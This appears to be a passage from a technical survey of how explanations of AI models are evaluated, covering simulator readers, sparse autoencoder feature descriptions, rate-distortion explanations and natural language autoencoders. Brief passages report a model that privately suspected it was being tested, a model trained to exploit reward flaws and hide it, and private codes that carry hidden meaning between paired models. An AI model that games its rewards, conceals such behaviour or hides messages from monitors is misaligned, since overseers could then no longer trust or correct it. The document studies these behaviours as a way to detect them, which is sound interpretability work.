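The last recommendation, to use a new task, matters most because it removes the shortcut that the others mainly reveal. Baer and colleagues did this for people with random curves, and Lage and colleagues did it with aliens. New tasks also matter more as simulators improve, since a more capable model can solve more tasks without help. The simulators in this study had at most 15 billion parameters and did no step-by-step reasoning, so larger models might make better use of explanations.

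### Training a reader from scratch

Researchers can also limit what the reader knows by training a model to act as the reader. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) treats the target model as a teacher and trains *student* models to imitate it. One student learns from examples of the teacher's answers, and another learns from the same examples with explanations. Neither gets explanations during the test. The score is how much more often the second student agrees with the teacher than the first does.

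A student model can't read an explanation as a person would, so the training procedure has to use the explanation. In *Learning to Scaffold* (2022), the student explains its own answers, and training penalises it when its explanations differ from the teacher's. For example, if the teacher's decision depended on the word "overdrawn", training would penalise a student that relied on "Tuesday", even if its answer was right.

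The score depends on the student, the training method and the number of examples. A large student with plenty of examples could imitate the teacher well without explanations, which would make every explanation look useless. *Evaluating Explanations* therefore varies both the student and the number of examples.

Students avoid one weakness of simulators, but they learn very differently from people. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) points out that the student-teacher researchers also ran a study with people and got significantly different results, though the student-teacher method was never meant to copy the human test. Its own method trains artificial readers on the information that participants in a planned human study would see. This makes the simulated test and the human study more alike, though the artificial readers still learn as machines do.

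### Scoring descriptions of features

Language models also judge explanations of the parts inside a model, such as the features that a sparse autoencoder finds. There can be many thousands of these features, far too many for people to examine. Researchers usually give a language model texts in which a feature is strongly active and ask it to describe what the texts have in common. Another language model, the *judge*, reads the description and predicts where the feature will be active in new texts. Here the description is the message and the feature's activity is the source.

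*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes three versions of the test. In *simulation*, the judge predicts how strongly each word or part of a word activates the feature. In *detection*, it predicts only whether anything in a passage activates it. In *fuzzing*, it predicts whether the highlighted part of a passage activates it.

The choice of test texts can make a poor description look good. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) gives the example of a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" scores well on an early version of the test because it covers every case in which the feature is active, and the score gives too little weight to other uses of "stop", in which the feature is inactive. Rare features cause the opposite problem. If a feature is active on one word in 10,000, a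 random sample may contain no active cases, and a judge that always predicts "inactive" will then be right every time.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* avoids this by asking the judge to rank three texts by a feature's activity, which is low in one, medium in another and high in the third. The score is the share of questions for which the whole order is right, so guessing gives one in six, or 16.7%. The paper tested this on 80 invented features, each with a correct description and a wrong one that swapped medium and high activity. The correct description got the higher ranking score for all 80 features. Scores based only on whether a feature is active were higher for the correct description on at most 22 features.

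The same paper includes a rare test of length, covering 2,240 features from 28 autoencoders. The instructions asked for descriptions of 15, 30 or 60 words:

| Words requested | Average words written | Orders fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 23.0 | 57.3% |
| 30 | 29.3 | 58.9% |
| 60 | 35.5 | 60.2% |

Asking for four times as many words produced descriptions only about one and a half times as long, so a curve of accuracy against length has to use actual word counts. At 23 words, accuracy was already 41 points above guessing, and about 12 more words raised it by only 2.9 points. The three lengths are too close together to show where accuracy levels off or whether it eventually falls.

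Hong and Roth found that the effect of length depends on what the extra words are. They explained a model's answers by quoting the parts of a passage that had influenced the model most. Going from one quoted sentence to three raised the average gain in exact matches from 13.8 to 16.9 points. Quoting one to three single words instead of sentences gave a gain close to zero. When another language model rewrote the evidence as one concise, fluent sentence, the gain was about 2 points.

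Results depend on the judge as well as the description. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* found that the features responsible for the largest share of activity were usually harder to describe than the rest. The researchers measured this difference on six autoencoders, using two models in every combination of writer and judge. The difference ranged from 3 points, when GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the descriptions and Mistral-7B judged them, to 19, when GPT-5.6 Sol did both.

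A description can also be accurate without being specific. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) analysed short labels that experts wrote for 722 features of two language models. The experts used only 235 different labels and gave 101 features the label "plural nouns". Identifying one feature among 722 takes log₂ 722, or 9.5 bits. The labels supply 6.65 bits on average, which leaves 2.85 bits of uncertainty, about as much as in a choice among seven features.

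Detection can't show whether a description distinguishes a feature from similar ones, because it tests each feature separately. A judge given the description "plural nouns" can predict the activity of all 101 features well. McCann proposes testing a description on pairs of texts, where one text activates the feature but not a similar feature, and the other activates only the similar feature. If the description fits both features equally well, the judge will be right only about half the time.

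Whether the overlap is a fault depends on the purpose of the description. Someone who wants to know when a feature is active loses nothing if another feature has the same description, but someone looking for the feature responsible for an error needs a description that distinguishes it from other features. They receive the same message but are trying to reconstruct different sources, so its distortion is different for each.

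A good score from a judge is weak evidence that a feature will be useful for other purposes. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ranked 90 autoencoders on detection and on *steering*, which means amplifying a feature to change what the model writes. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.30, which means they put about 65% of pairs of autoencoders in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance.

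### Checking simulators against people

A simulator, like a perceptual metric, needs to be checked against people. Researchers would give people and the simulator the same explanations, ask both to predict what the model does in the same cases, and compare their accuracy. Some of the explanations should be new, because researchers may have adjusted the simulator's prompt until it agreed with people on the old ones.

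The check also has to cover explanations of several lengths. The table repeats the loan officers' invented error rates for method A and adds invented ones for a simulator.

| Words | Officers' errors | Simulator's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 30% | 24% |
| 50 | 25% | 19% |
| 100 | 23% | 16% |
| 200 | 24% | 14% |
| 400 | 29% | 13% |

Up to 100 words, the simulator ranks the explanations as the officers' results do. Over all five lengths, the rank correlation is only 0.3. A bank that relied on the simulator would choose the 400-word version, and its officers' error rate would be 29% instead of 23%. The rankings differ because long explanations tire people but may not have the same effect on a language model. The simulator's lower error rates wouldn't matter by themselves, since a constant gap would leave the ranking unchanged.

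Finally, the check should include explanations written to raise the simulator's score, since VMAF scores matched viewers' judgments well until people began tuning videos for the metric. The explanation that only names the classes is a simple example. It reveals the hidden labels, but loan officers who can already see the words "approve" and "refuse" would learn nothing from it.

The existing evidence only partly covers whether language models can stand in for human readers. ConSim relies on *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024), which repeated a published human study with seven language models as the participants. In the human study, people rated explanations of an app's decisions about whether drivers were over the alcohol limit or whether chemicals were safe, then predicted its decisions on new cases. The language models reproduced most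 of the original conclusions about two types of explanation, but the results varied between models and depended on whether a model was shown its earlier answers. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that there is no proof that people would rank ConSim's methods as the simulators did.

Paulo and Belrose report closer agreement on a different task. They showed a reader five short texts, four of which activated a feature, and asked which was the odd one out. Over 56 features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.85 with human accuracy. Two people who did the task separately had a correlation of 0.87 with each other, so 0.85 is about as high as it could be. The smallest language model in the comparison agreed less with people, at 0.64 on a slightly different measure.

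The human participants in that study were the researchers themselves, and nobody read a description. So the result supports using language models to judge whether examples have something in common, but not to judge written explanations. Paulo and Belrose were also reassured that people usually did better than the language model, which suggests that it wasn't finding patterns too obscure for people, though stronger models may do so.

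Hong and Roth's study of GPT-4's explanations offers the most direct comparison of predictions by AI judges and human volunteers. The explanations improved the AI judges' predictions far more than the volunteers'. Part of the gap arose because only the AI judges could decline to answer, but a metric with such a gap would greatly exaggerate how much explanations help people.

Other studies compare language models' ratings of explanations with people's. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) has 14 language models rate explanations of recommendations on six qualities and compares some of those ratings with people's. Even close agreement wouldn't show that a language model can stand in for people when the task is to predict a model, because people's ratings of explanations are a poor guide to how well they predict the model.

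An older experiment compared people with a machine reader at ten explanation lengths, measured by how much of a photograph was revealed. In *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, Biessmann and Refiano (2019) used three heatmap methods to reveal between 5% and 60% of the pixels in photographs of faces, starting with those the heatmap marked as most important. At each length, 62 people said whether the face was happy or angry, or that they didn't know. The machine reader was the classifier that the heatmaps explained, and it received the same partly hidden faces.

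People did best with guided backpropagation and worst with the simplest method. The gap was widest when they could see about 15% of the pixels. The classifier's accuracy did not rank the methods consistently. In *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021), a shorter account of the experiment, Biessmann and Refiano add that the worst method for people was sometimes the best for the classifier.

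However, the classifier's F1 score was only 0.59 even on complete photographs, so its results may have been inconsistent simply because it was often guessing. People were also identifying emotions rather than predicting the classifier's output. The experiment is a good reason to distrust a target model as a judge of its own explanations, but it provides little evidence about language models.

A proper check would need a human study about as large as the one the simulator is supposed to replace. This could still be worthwhile if the bank then used the simulator for hundreds of comparisons of similar explanations. The bank would have to repeat at least part of the check if it switched to a different simulator, began explaining a different kind of model, or wrote explanations for applicants instead of loan officers.

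## Explanations optimised for a machine reader

Simulators score existing explanations, but some other methods use a machine reader to create them, by searching or training for the message that gives the reader the least error for its length. These methods resemble codecs more closely than anything else in explainable AI, because they pair an encoder with a decoder and optimise for both length and error.

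| Method | Message | Decoder | Error | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate-distortion explanation | The parts of an input to keep | The target model | Change in the model's output when the other parts are random | Number of parts |
| Sparse autoencoder | A few features and their strengths | A sum of fixed patterns | Distance from the original activation | Bits |
| Natural language autoencoder | A few short paragraphs | A second language model | Distance from the original activation | At most about 500 tokens |

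An *activation* here is the list of numbers that one layer of a network produces at one point in the input, such as a single token.

### Keeping the parts of the input that fix the answer

Macdonald and colleagues look for the smallest part of an input that is enough to settle a classifier's answer. Let x be the input, Φ the classifier's score and S the set of features to keep. Let y be a copy of x with random values in place of every feature outside S. The distortion of S and the rate-distortion function are then

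$$D(S)=E\left[\tfrac12\left(\Phi(x)-\Phi(y)\right)^2\right],\qquad R(\epsilon)=\min\{|S|:D(S)\le\epsilon\}$$

Unlike Shannon's function, this R counts features instead of bits and describes a single input instead of an average over many.

Suppose a loan application has ten yes/no answers, and the bank's model refuses anyone with high debts who also has either no savings or a short credit history. One applicant has all three problems. We keep some of her answers and set each of the others by a coin toss. For a yes/no model, the distortion is half the chance that the decision changes.

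| Answers kept | Chance that the model still refuses | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 0.3125 |
| Savings | 50% | 0.25 |
| Debts | 75% | 0.125 |
| Debts and savings | 100% | 0 |

So R(0) is 2 and R(0.125) is 1. The shortest explanation isn't always unique, since debts and credit history would work as well as debts and savings.

With ten answers, a computer can try all 1,024 sets, but with 100 there are about 10³⁰, and checking even one exactly can mean going through every way of filling in the rest. Macdonald and colleagues prove that deciding whether k features are enough is complete for NP^PP, a class that computer scientists believe is much harder than NP. They also prove that, unless P = NP, no fast (polynomial-time) algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ of the smallest, for any α between 0 and 1, where d is the number of features. Keeping every feature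 already gives a set within a factor of d of the smallest, so no fast algorithm can guarantee a much better result.

The proof builds a classifier around the standard hard problem of deciding whether any setting of some on/off variables makes a formula true. The classifier answers "yes" if the formula is true or if every switch in a long row is on. In the input to explain, everything is on. Each variable has several copies and counts as on only if all its copies are on, so a variable that we don't keep is almost always off. If some setting makes the formula true, keeping the variables that are on in that setting almost guarantees a "yes". If no setting does, only the switches can produce a "yes", so we have to keep nearly all of them. The row can be very long, so even a rough estimate of the smallest set's size would show whether the formula can be made true.

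This is a worst case, and the bank's model may be much easier to explain. In practice, Macdonald and colleagues give each feature a weight between 0 and 1, mix its true value with a random one in that proportion, and minimise

$$D(s)+\lambda\sum_i s_i$$

where λ is the price of length. Their method uses an approximation of the distortion and may stop at a solution that isn't the best. On two sets of images it still did better than established methods, especially when the explanation kept few pixels.

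*Zorro* applies the same idea to networks that classify the nodes of a graph using the information attached to each node and its neighbours. It measures *fidelity*, the chance that the predicted class stays the same when everything outside the explanation is random. Starting with an empty explanation, it adds whichever node or feature raises fidelity most, and stops when fidelity passes a chosen threshold. If the test set everything outside the explanation to zero instead, an empty explanation could pass. For example, a model that outputs "yes" whenever its inputs add up to zero or more also outputs "yes" when every input is zero.

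The table shows results for one type of network on Cora, a set of scientific papers linked by citations. *Zorro* reports the size of an explanation as an entropy, and the third column gives the equivalent number of equally weighted features.

| Method | Entropy of the feature weights | Equivalent number of features | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty explanation | – | 0 | 0.15 |
| Gradients | 4.08 | 59 | 0.15 |
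| GNNExplainer | 7.27 | about 1,430 | 0.71 |
| Zorro, threshold 0.85 | 1.91 | 7 | 0.87 |
| Zorro, threshold 0.98 | 2.69 | 15 | 0.97 |

Cora has 1,433 features, so GNNExplainer, an earlier method that gives every feature a weight, was spreading its weights almost evenly over all of them. The two Zorro rows are points on a rate-distortion curve, where roughly doubling the number of features cuts the error from 13% to 3%. Zorro's high fidelity is expected because it optimises fidelity, but it also beat the other methods on Cora in a test it hadn't optimised for, where the researchers blanked out the remaining inputs instead of randomising them.

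In all these tests, the decoder is the target model. A person sees which features the explanation keeps but can't run the model on them. In the loan example this hardly matters, because the kept answers amount to the rule that the model refuses anyone with high debts and no savings. The rule covers a quarter of possible applications and gives no prediction for the rest. Anchor, which gives rules of this kind, produced no significant gain in Hase and Bansal's tests with students. When the features are pixels, the explanation is only a heatmap. Colin and colleagues suggested that heatmaps show where to look but not what matters there.

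### Counting the bits in a sparse autoencoder

An *autoencoder* is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a restricted code. In a *sparse autoencoder*, the code is a long list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given input. Each feature has a fixed pattern, and the decoder multiplies each pattern by its feature's strength and adds up the results:

$$\hat x=\sum_i z_i d_i$$

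Here x̂ is the rebuilt activation, $z_i$ is the strength of feature i and $d_i$ is its pattern. Training reduces the distance between x̂ and the original activation while keeping few features active.

Researchers often treat a code with fewer active features as easier to interpret. Taken to its limit, this measure favours a useless code. With a large enough dictionary, every activation can have its own feature, so only one feature is active at a time and the code is a lookup table.

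Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose counting bits instead. They imagine sending activations to a friend, together with the decoder that rebuilds them. The friend needs the decoder only once, so its length hardly matters when there are many activations, and the counts below leave it out. Suppose 32 features out of 16,384 are active. There are about $2^{330}$ ways to choose them, so identifying them takes about 330 bits. Sending their strengths at 7 bits each takes another 224, for a total of about 554.

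Ayonrinde and colleagues use a simpler upper bound. For L active features, a dictionary of D features and B bits per strength, it is

$$L\,(B+\log_2 D)$$

This bound gives 448 bits instead of 330 for naming the 32 features, because listing them one at a time also encodes their order. The table applies this bound to one layer of GPT-2, an early language model.

| Code | What it sends for each token | Bits |
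|---|---|---|
| No autoencoder | 768 numbers at 7 bits each | 5,376 |
| Typical sparse autoencoder | 65 features out of 25,000, with strengths | 1,405 |
| One feature for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 feature out of 50,257¹²⁸, with its strength | 2,006 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues print 13,993 bits for the last row because they multiplied the 1,999 bits for naming the feature by 7 instead of adding 7, but the ranking is the same either way. The comparison favours the sparse autoencoder because it loses some information (it explains 93% of the variation in the activations), while Ayonrinde and colleagues treat the other two codes as exact.

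They also trained autoencoders of different widths on images of handwritten digits, all with about the same reconstruction error. The widest used few features at a time, and its features looked like whole digits. The narrowest's features looked like small fragments or blurs. The shortest description came from an autoencoder of intermediate width, whose features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Pen strokes fit most people's idea of a good explanation of a digit, but this is one example, and the researchers judged the features by eye.

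Counting bits and counting features can give opposite answers. Suppose concepts A and B occur independently, each half the time. One autoencoder has a feature for each concept, and another has separate features for "A only", "B only" and "both".

| Features | Average number active | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 2 |
| A only, B only, both | 0.75 | 2.43 |

The second autoencoder is sparser but takes more bits, and most people would find it less natural. If A and B usually occurred together, a feature for "both" could save bits.

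A short code can still be impossible to read. A more complicated decoder might compress the activations further by letting each feature's effect depend on all the others. Ayonrinde and colleagues rule this out with a condition they call *independent additivity*, which requires the explanation of several features together to be roughly the sum of their separate explanations. Otherwise a reader would have to learn how features interact, and 16,384 features form 134 million pairs. The condition allows some structure, such as a "bird" feature that is active only when "animal" is, because a reader can still understand that small family without the rest of the dictionary.

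*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the condition a little further by grouping features into blocks. Some concepts vary continuously, such as the direction in which a curve bends. An ordinary sparse autoencoder splits such a concept into many features, each for a narrow range of directions. A single block can cover the whole range, and the numbers inside it give the direction.

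The length of the description then has four parts: which blocks are active, the numbers inside them, a correction for what they miss, and a share of the cost of the dictionary. Naming k active blocks out of G takes

$$\log_2\binom{G}{k}$$

bits. If the 16,384 features form 4,096 blocks of four, naming eight active blocks takes about 81 bits. This still allows 32 non-zero numbers, which took 330 bits to locate when they could be anywhere.

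For activations from DINOv3, a vision model, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single features, and blocks of two to four were best. Fel and colleagues also used machine readers to set the permitted error, degrading the activations until simple classifiers could no longer use them well. Recognising and outlining objects required about 80% of the variation, and estimating depth required about 90%.

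A block may be harder for a person to read than its bit count suggests. Its individual numbers have no fixed meaning, because rotating the block's axes changes all of them without changing what they represent. Fel and colleagues therefore plot many examples and colour them by their position within the block. Someone who receives only the numbers would first have to learn what each position represents.

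### Which description should be short

The sparse code would take about 350,000 bits to describe one layer's activity over a 500-word page, at 554 bits for each of the page's 630 tokens. The page itself takes about 3,000 bits. Anyone who has the model could run it on the page and get the activity exactly, so for them the text is a far shorter message than the sparse code, though it doesn't explain how the model works.

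In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) ultimately want a short description of a network's computation, meaning the steps that turn the input into the output. A sparse autoencoder instead gives a short description of the network's activations. Their method splits the network's parameters into small components and looks for the few that matter on each input. They treat the number and simplicity of these components as a stand-in for how short the description of the computation is, and say there is no general measure yet of how simple a component's computation is.

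They give an example of how a short description can go wrong. For each training input, someone could invent a component that produces the right output and mark it as the only one that matters for that input. The description would use one component per input and make no errors, but its writer would not have looked inside the network.

To rule this out, Bushnaq and colleagues require the output to stay the same when any combination of the supposedly unimportant components is removed, not just all of them at once. The lookup table fails this requirement because leaving its other invented components in place would disrupt the answer. In tests on a small language model with 67 million parameters, their own components met the requirement only partly, as a long enough search could still find combinations that drastically changed the output.

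A description of the computation could be short and accurate but still not help people predict the model. A count of its bits may include the length of the dictionary, but it doesn't measure whether a person can learn the dictionary.

### Describing an activation in words

A sparse autoencoder's features need labels before anyone can read them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that avoids this step by encoding activations in ordinary English. The system, developed at Anthropic, has two parts, which both start as copies of the target model. The *verbaliser* receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The *reconstructor* estimates the original activation from those paragraphs alone.

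If h is the activation, z the text and AR(z) the rebuilt activation, training minimises

$$\mathcal L=E\left[\lVert h-\text{AR}(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$1-\frac{\mathcal L}{E\left[\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2\right]}$$

Always guessing the average activation h̄ scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. A score of 0.7 means the squared error is 30% of the squared error from always guessing h̄.

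The loss does not require the text to be readable or true. Without preparation, the verbaliser wrote nonsense, because it had never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore began with a *warm start*. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 passages of text and asked it what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. After this training alone, the reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations.

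In the main training, the verbaliser writes descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning rewards it for those that let the reconstructor rebuild the activation most accurately. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. The finished systems for three Claude models explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

A second term in the objective, a *KL penalty*, keeps the text readable. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here the penalty grows as the verbaliser's choice of words moves away from what it was after the warm start. It is a little like the realism condition in Blau and Michaeli's version of rate-distortion theory, except that it applies to the message instead of the reconstruction. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled even as the reconstruction improved.

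Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the text, shuffled its points and translated it into French to test whether it carried hidden information. These changes reduced the score only slightly, so the reconstructor wasn't relying much on exact wording or order.

They also have evidence that the descriptions are useful:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, as if the model took the user for a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.
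- When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", the description mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed it to mention a mouse, rebuilt the activation from both versions and added the difference to the model's own activation. The change of rhyme worked about half the time.
- In 10 of 16 safety and ability tests, descriptions suggested in more than 5% of transcripts that the model suspected a test. In 7 of those 10, the model never said so in its output.
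- AI agents investigated a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and hide this. With the descriptions, some agents found the cause without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

The Russian case is the best evidence that people can learn something from these descriptions, because the researchers went on to find the faulty data. The investigation of the deceptive model is harder to interpret, because the verbaliser started as a copy of that model and already had whatever the model had learned about the flaws. It may have drawn on that knowledge (side information, in coding terms) as well as on the activation.

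The length is also a problem for human readers. Each description is about 500 tokens, or 400 words, and takes over a minute and a half to read at 240 words a minute. A transcript of 10,000 tokens has 10,000 activations in the layer under study, so reading a description of each would take about 280 hours. Researchers therefore read a small selection or have a language model search the descriptions.

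### Does good reconstruction mean true statements?

The descriptions often contain false statements, or *confabulations*. One description, produced for a passage about Korean historical records, named a source that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were true more often than statements about details, and that statements recurring at neighbouring tokens were more reliable. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes and checking anything important by another method.

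Reconstruction improved during training, but the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat. When the researchers deleted statements one at a time, removing true ones damaged the reconstruction more on average than removing false ones, but the results were too noisy to show whether a particular statement was true.

Another group tested how much the warm start matters, using Anthropic's code and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained one autoencoder normally and another on summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements. Claude then judged how many statements in the finished descriptions were true of the original passage.

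| Warm start | True statements after the warm start | True statements after full training | Final variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal summaries | 21% | 7.6% | 70% |
| False summaries | 0.08% | 0.7% | 68% |

The two autoencoders rebuilt activations almost equally well, but one made about ten times as many true statements as the other. In the normal version, training for better reconstruction made the statements less accurate.

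Both kinds of summary usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and this may explain much of the result. An autoencoder that learned to write only the final paragraph, which describes the last word, still explained 67% of the variance. The rest of the text may therefore add little, so training may do little to make it accurate.

Training did remove some useless text. When the researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, it disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps. The sentence took up space without helping the reconstructor, because it was the same for every activation. A false sentence can still help if it varies with the activation.

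These percentages come from a small model with little training data. Anthropic's descriptions for Opus 4.6 were more accurate: 64% of statements about themes were true, as were 28% of those naming people or things and 24% of those giving details. However, that system explained only 61% of the variance, less than either Qwen version. Different models judged the two sets of statements, so the comparison is rough, but it does not support using reconstruction as a measure of truth.

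In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) checked individual statements in another way, by taking descriptions from a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, changing one specific claim at a time to a false alternative, and measuring whether the reconstruction got worse. Only about 2% of the 1,517 changes made a clear difference. Paraphrasing the text had little effect, but hiding its content words ruined the reconstruction, which suggests that the score depended mostly on the gist.

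The 2% is a lower bound because the test isn't very sensitive. When the activation was known to contain a topic, a version of the test detected it only 28% of the time. Simple classifiers reading the activation recovered specific facts only about a third as well as the gist, although the model's next-token predictions did reflect such facts. The verbaliser may therefore have been filling in details that it couldn't easily read from the activation.

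Dingeto found a different problem in small artificial worlds where the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs with standard training, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed *private codes*, false statements that the reconstructor still relied on. To give an invented example, the pair might use "a red coat" for every story set in a market, whatever anyone was wearing.

Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen this verbaliser's text. For the parts of the text that carried private codes, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims kept their effect. If the new reconstructor had simply been worse at the task, the true claims should have lost their effect too.

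This test can catch codes that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' rewriting would miss. For example, translating "a red coat" into French gives "un manteau rouge", which means the same thing and could still serve as the same signal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' results are therefore evidence against codes hidden in word order or phrasing, but not against false statements that have acquired a private meaning. Dingeto found the codes only in small artificial settings, so they may not be common in Anthropic's systems.

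Dingeto's remedy is to train the target model so that chosen facts are easy to read from its activations. In the artificial worlds, new verbalisers then stated those facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, the verbalisers were right only about 45% of the time, though a simple classifier reading the activation could pick out most of the false claims. This method could help developers of new models, but it doesn't explain an existing model as it stands, because the training changes it.

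Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that better training wouldn't remove the underlying problem, because a text only has to identify an activation for the reconstructor to rebuild it. Suppose a description says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be all the reconstructor needs. If so, deleting the statement about softening bad news would leave the score unchanged, and a false statement, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, might lower it very little.

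A true description can identify something without explaining it. When a language model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it may represent Texas before answering "Austin". "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first shows how the model got from Dallas to Texas. A reconstructor that only needed to recover Texas would score both descriptions equally.

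Šekrst and Geld prefer tests that change the activation and observe what the model does. In earlier work on the Dallas question, researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas feature had not contributed to the original answer, the swap should have made no difference.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made changes of this kind, including the one to the rhyme. Šekrst and Geld accept that these changes show the edited words can affect the model's behaviour, but not that they show the words correctly describe the activation's role. They make a similar point about the evidence that the model suspects it is being tested. An activation that only registered artificial-looking prompts would also respond more to tests than to ordinary use, even if the model had no belief about being tested.

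They argue convincingly against treating the reconstruction score as evidence for a particular statement. Their argument is weaker against the use Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend, which is finding hypotheses and checking them separately. The problem is greatest when separate checks are hardest, such as when a model hides its aims and there is no known right answer to compare with.

### What a person gets from the same text

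If a machine reader reconstructs an activation much better with a text than without it, the text must contain information about that activation. Whether a person can extract that information depends on what the words mean to them.

Suppose the bank trains two programs together, one to write a sentence about each application and the other to predict the model's decision from that sentence. They might end up using "cheerful" for every refused applicant and "gloomy" for every approved one. The second program would make no errors, but a loan officer who took "cheerful" as a good sign would get every decision wrong. Testing the sentences on a program that wasn't trained with the first one would reveal the problem before the bank recruited any officers.

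A person may be unable to predict the model from an explanation even when every word has its normal meaning. Anthropic's reconstructor starts as a copy of the target model's own layers, so a phrase like "Korean historical records" can produce an activation close to the right one. Its low error therefore depends on information that isn't in the explanation. A historian knows far more about Korea but doesn't know how those layers process the subject.

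A text can also score poorly with the reconstructor and still help people. If the statement about softening bad news is true, a person could use it to predict that the model will be blunter when the news is good, even though the statement may add nothing to the reconstruction. An explanation optimised only for a machine reader could leave out this kind of statement.

The machine and the person also have different tasks. The autoencoders reconstruct one layer's activation at one point in an input the model has already received, whereas simulatability concerns how well a person can predict the model's outputs on new or altered inputs. Even with a perfect copy of the activation, a loan officer would have only a list of numbers and would still have to work out what the model would do with the next application.

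For heatmaps, Biessmann and Refiano's experiment with partly hidden faces gives some evidence that human and machine readers disagree. A comparable experiment for natural language autoencoders would measure how accurately people perform counterfactual simulation with and without the descriptions. It could include descriptions with equal reconstruction scores but different shares of true statements, such as those from the two Qwen autoencoders, to test whether the difference affects people's accuracy.

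## How much behaviour a human-sized explanation can convey

Some limits on explanations hold whoever writes or reads them. A message of k bits can take only $2^k$ forms, so it can distinguish at most $2^k$ models. Suppose a bank owns 1,000 models that all behave differently and sends its officers a 9-bit message about the one in use. Nine bits allow only 512 messages, so some models must share one, and an officer who receives a shared message can't be right about every model it might stand for. Allowing shorter messages as well less than doubles the number of possible messages, to $2^{k+1}-1$.

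Several recent papers use this kind of counting to prove limits on explanation. Most of their results apply more narrowly than they first seem to, and some of the theorems are wrong as stated.

### Exact explanations

The proofs use Kolmogorov complexity, K(g), as the measure of an explanation g. K(g) is the size in bits of the shortest program for g. The choice of programming language changes K(g) by at most a constant, because adding a translator of fixed length lets a program in one language run in another. No algorithm can calculate K(g) for every g, so it is useful in proofs but not for measurement.

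For a target model f, Rao's error function (the least error with k bits) and complexity function (the fewest bits for an error of δ) are

$$\varepsilon_f(k)=\inf_{g:\,K(g)\le k}\mathcal E(f,g),\qquad \kappa_f(\delta)=\min\{k:\ \text{some } g \text{ has } K(g)\le k \text{ and } \mathcal E(f,g)\le\delta\}$$

The error $\mathcal E$ can be the average over a set of inputs or the largest error on any input.

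Suppose an explanation g gives the output of the model f on every input. Then g and f are the same function, so any program for g is also a program for f, and its length is at least K(f), the length of the shortest such program. That shortest program is itself an exact explanation, so $\kappa_f(0)=K(f)$.

This implies very little about explanations that are slightly wrong. Suppose a model sees 20 yes/no features, which can combine in 1,048,576 ways. It refuses everyone with high debts and approves everyone else, except for 1,000 random combinations, where it does the opposite. Listing the exceptions takes about 11,500 bits, or nearly four pages at 3,000 bits a page. But "refuse anyone with high debts" is wrong for only 0.1% of the combinations.

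Rao derives a lower limit on the worst-case error of explanations that are too short to be exact. The limit equals the smallest possible change to a single output. For a yes/no model, this means only that the explanation is wrong on at least one input, whether it is a hundred bits too short or a billion. Rao also argues that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can follow and negligible error, because the error grows as the gap in complexity widens. But the limit doesn't grow with the gap, so the argument rules out zero error but not negligible error.

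Another of Rao's theorems states that beyond some length, each extra bit reduces the error by no more than the one before. This is trivially true because the error is zero once the explanation is K(f) bits long, so further bits cannot reduce it.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, extend the result on exact explanations to models that answer at random, as chatbots do, and connect it to how well the model performs. Let Q(y|x) be the probability that the model gives output y for input x, and let ℓ be the length in bits of an explanation from which someone could calculate all the model's probabilities for x. Let C(y|x) be the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. Then

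$$-\log_2 Q(y|x)+\ell+2\log_2(\ell+1)\ \ge\ C(y|x)+c$$

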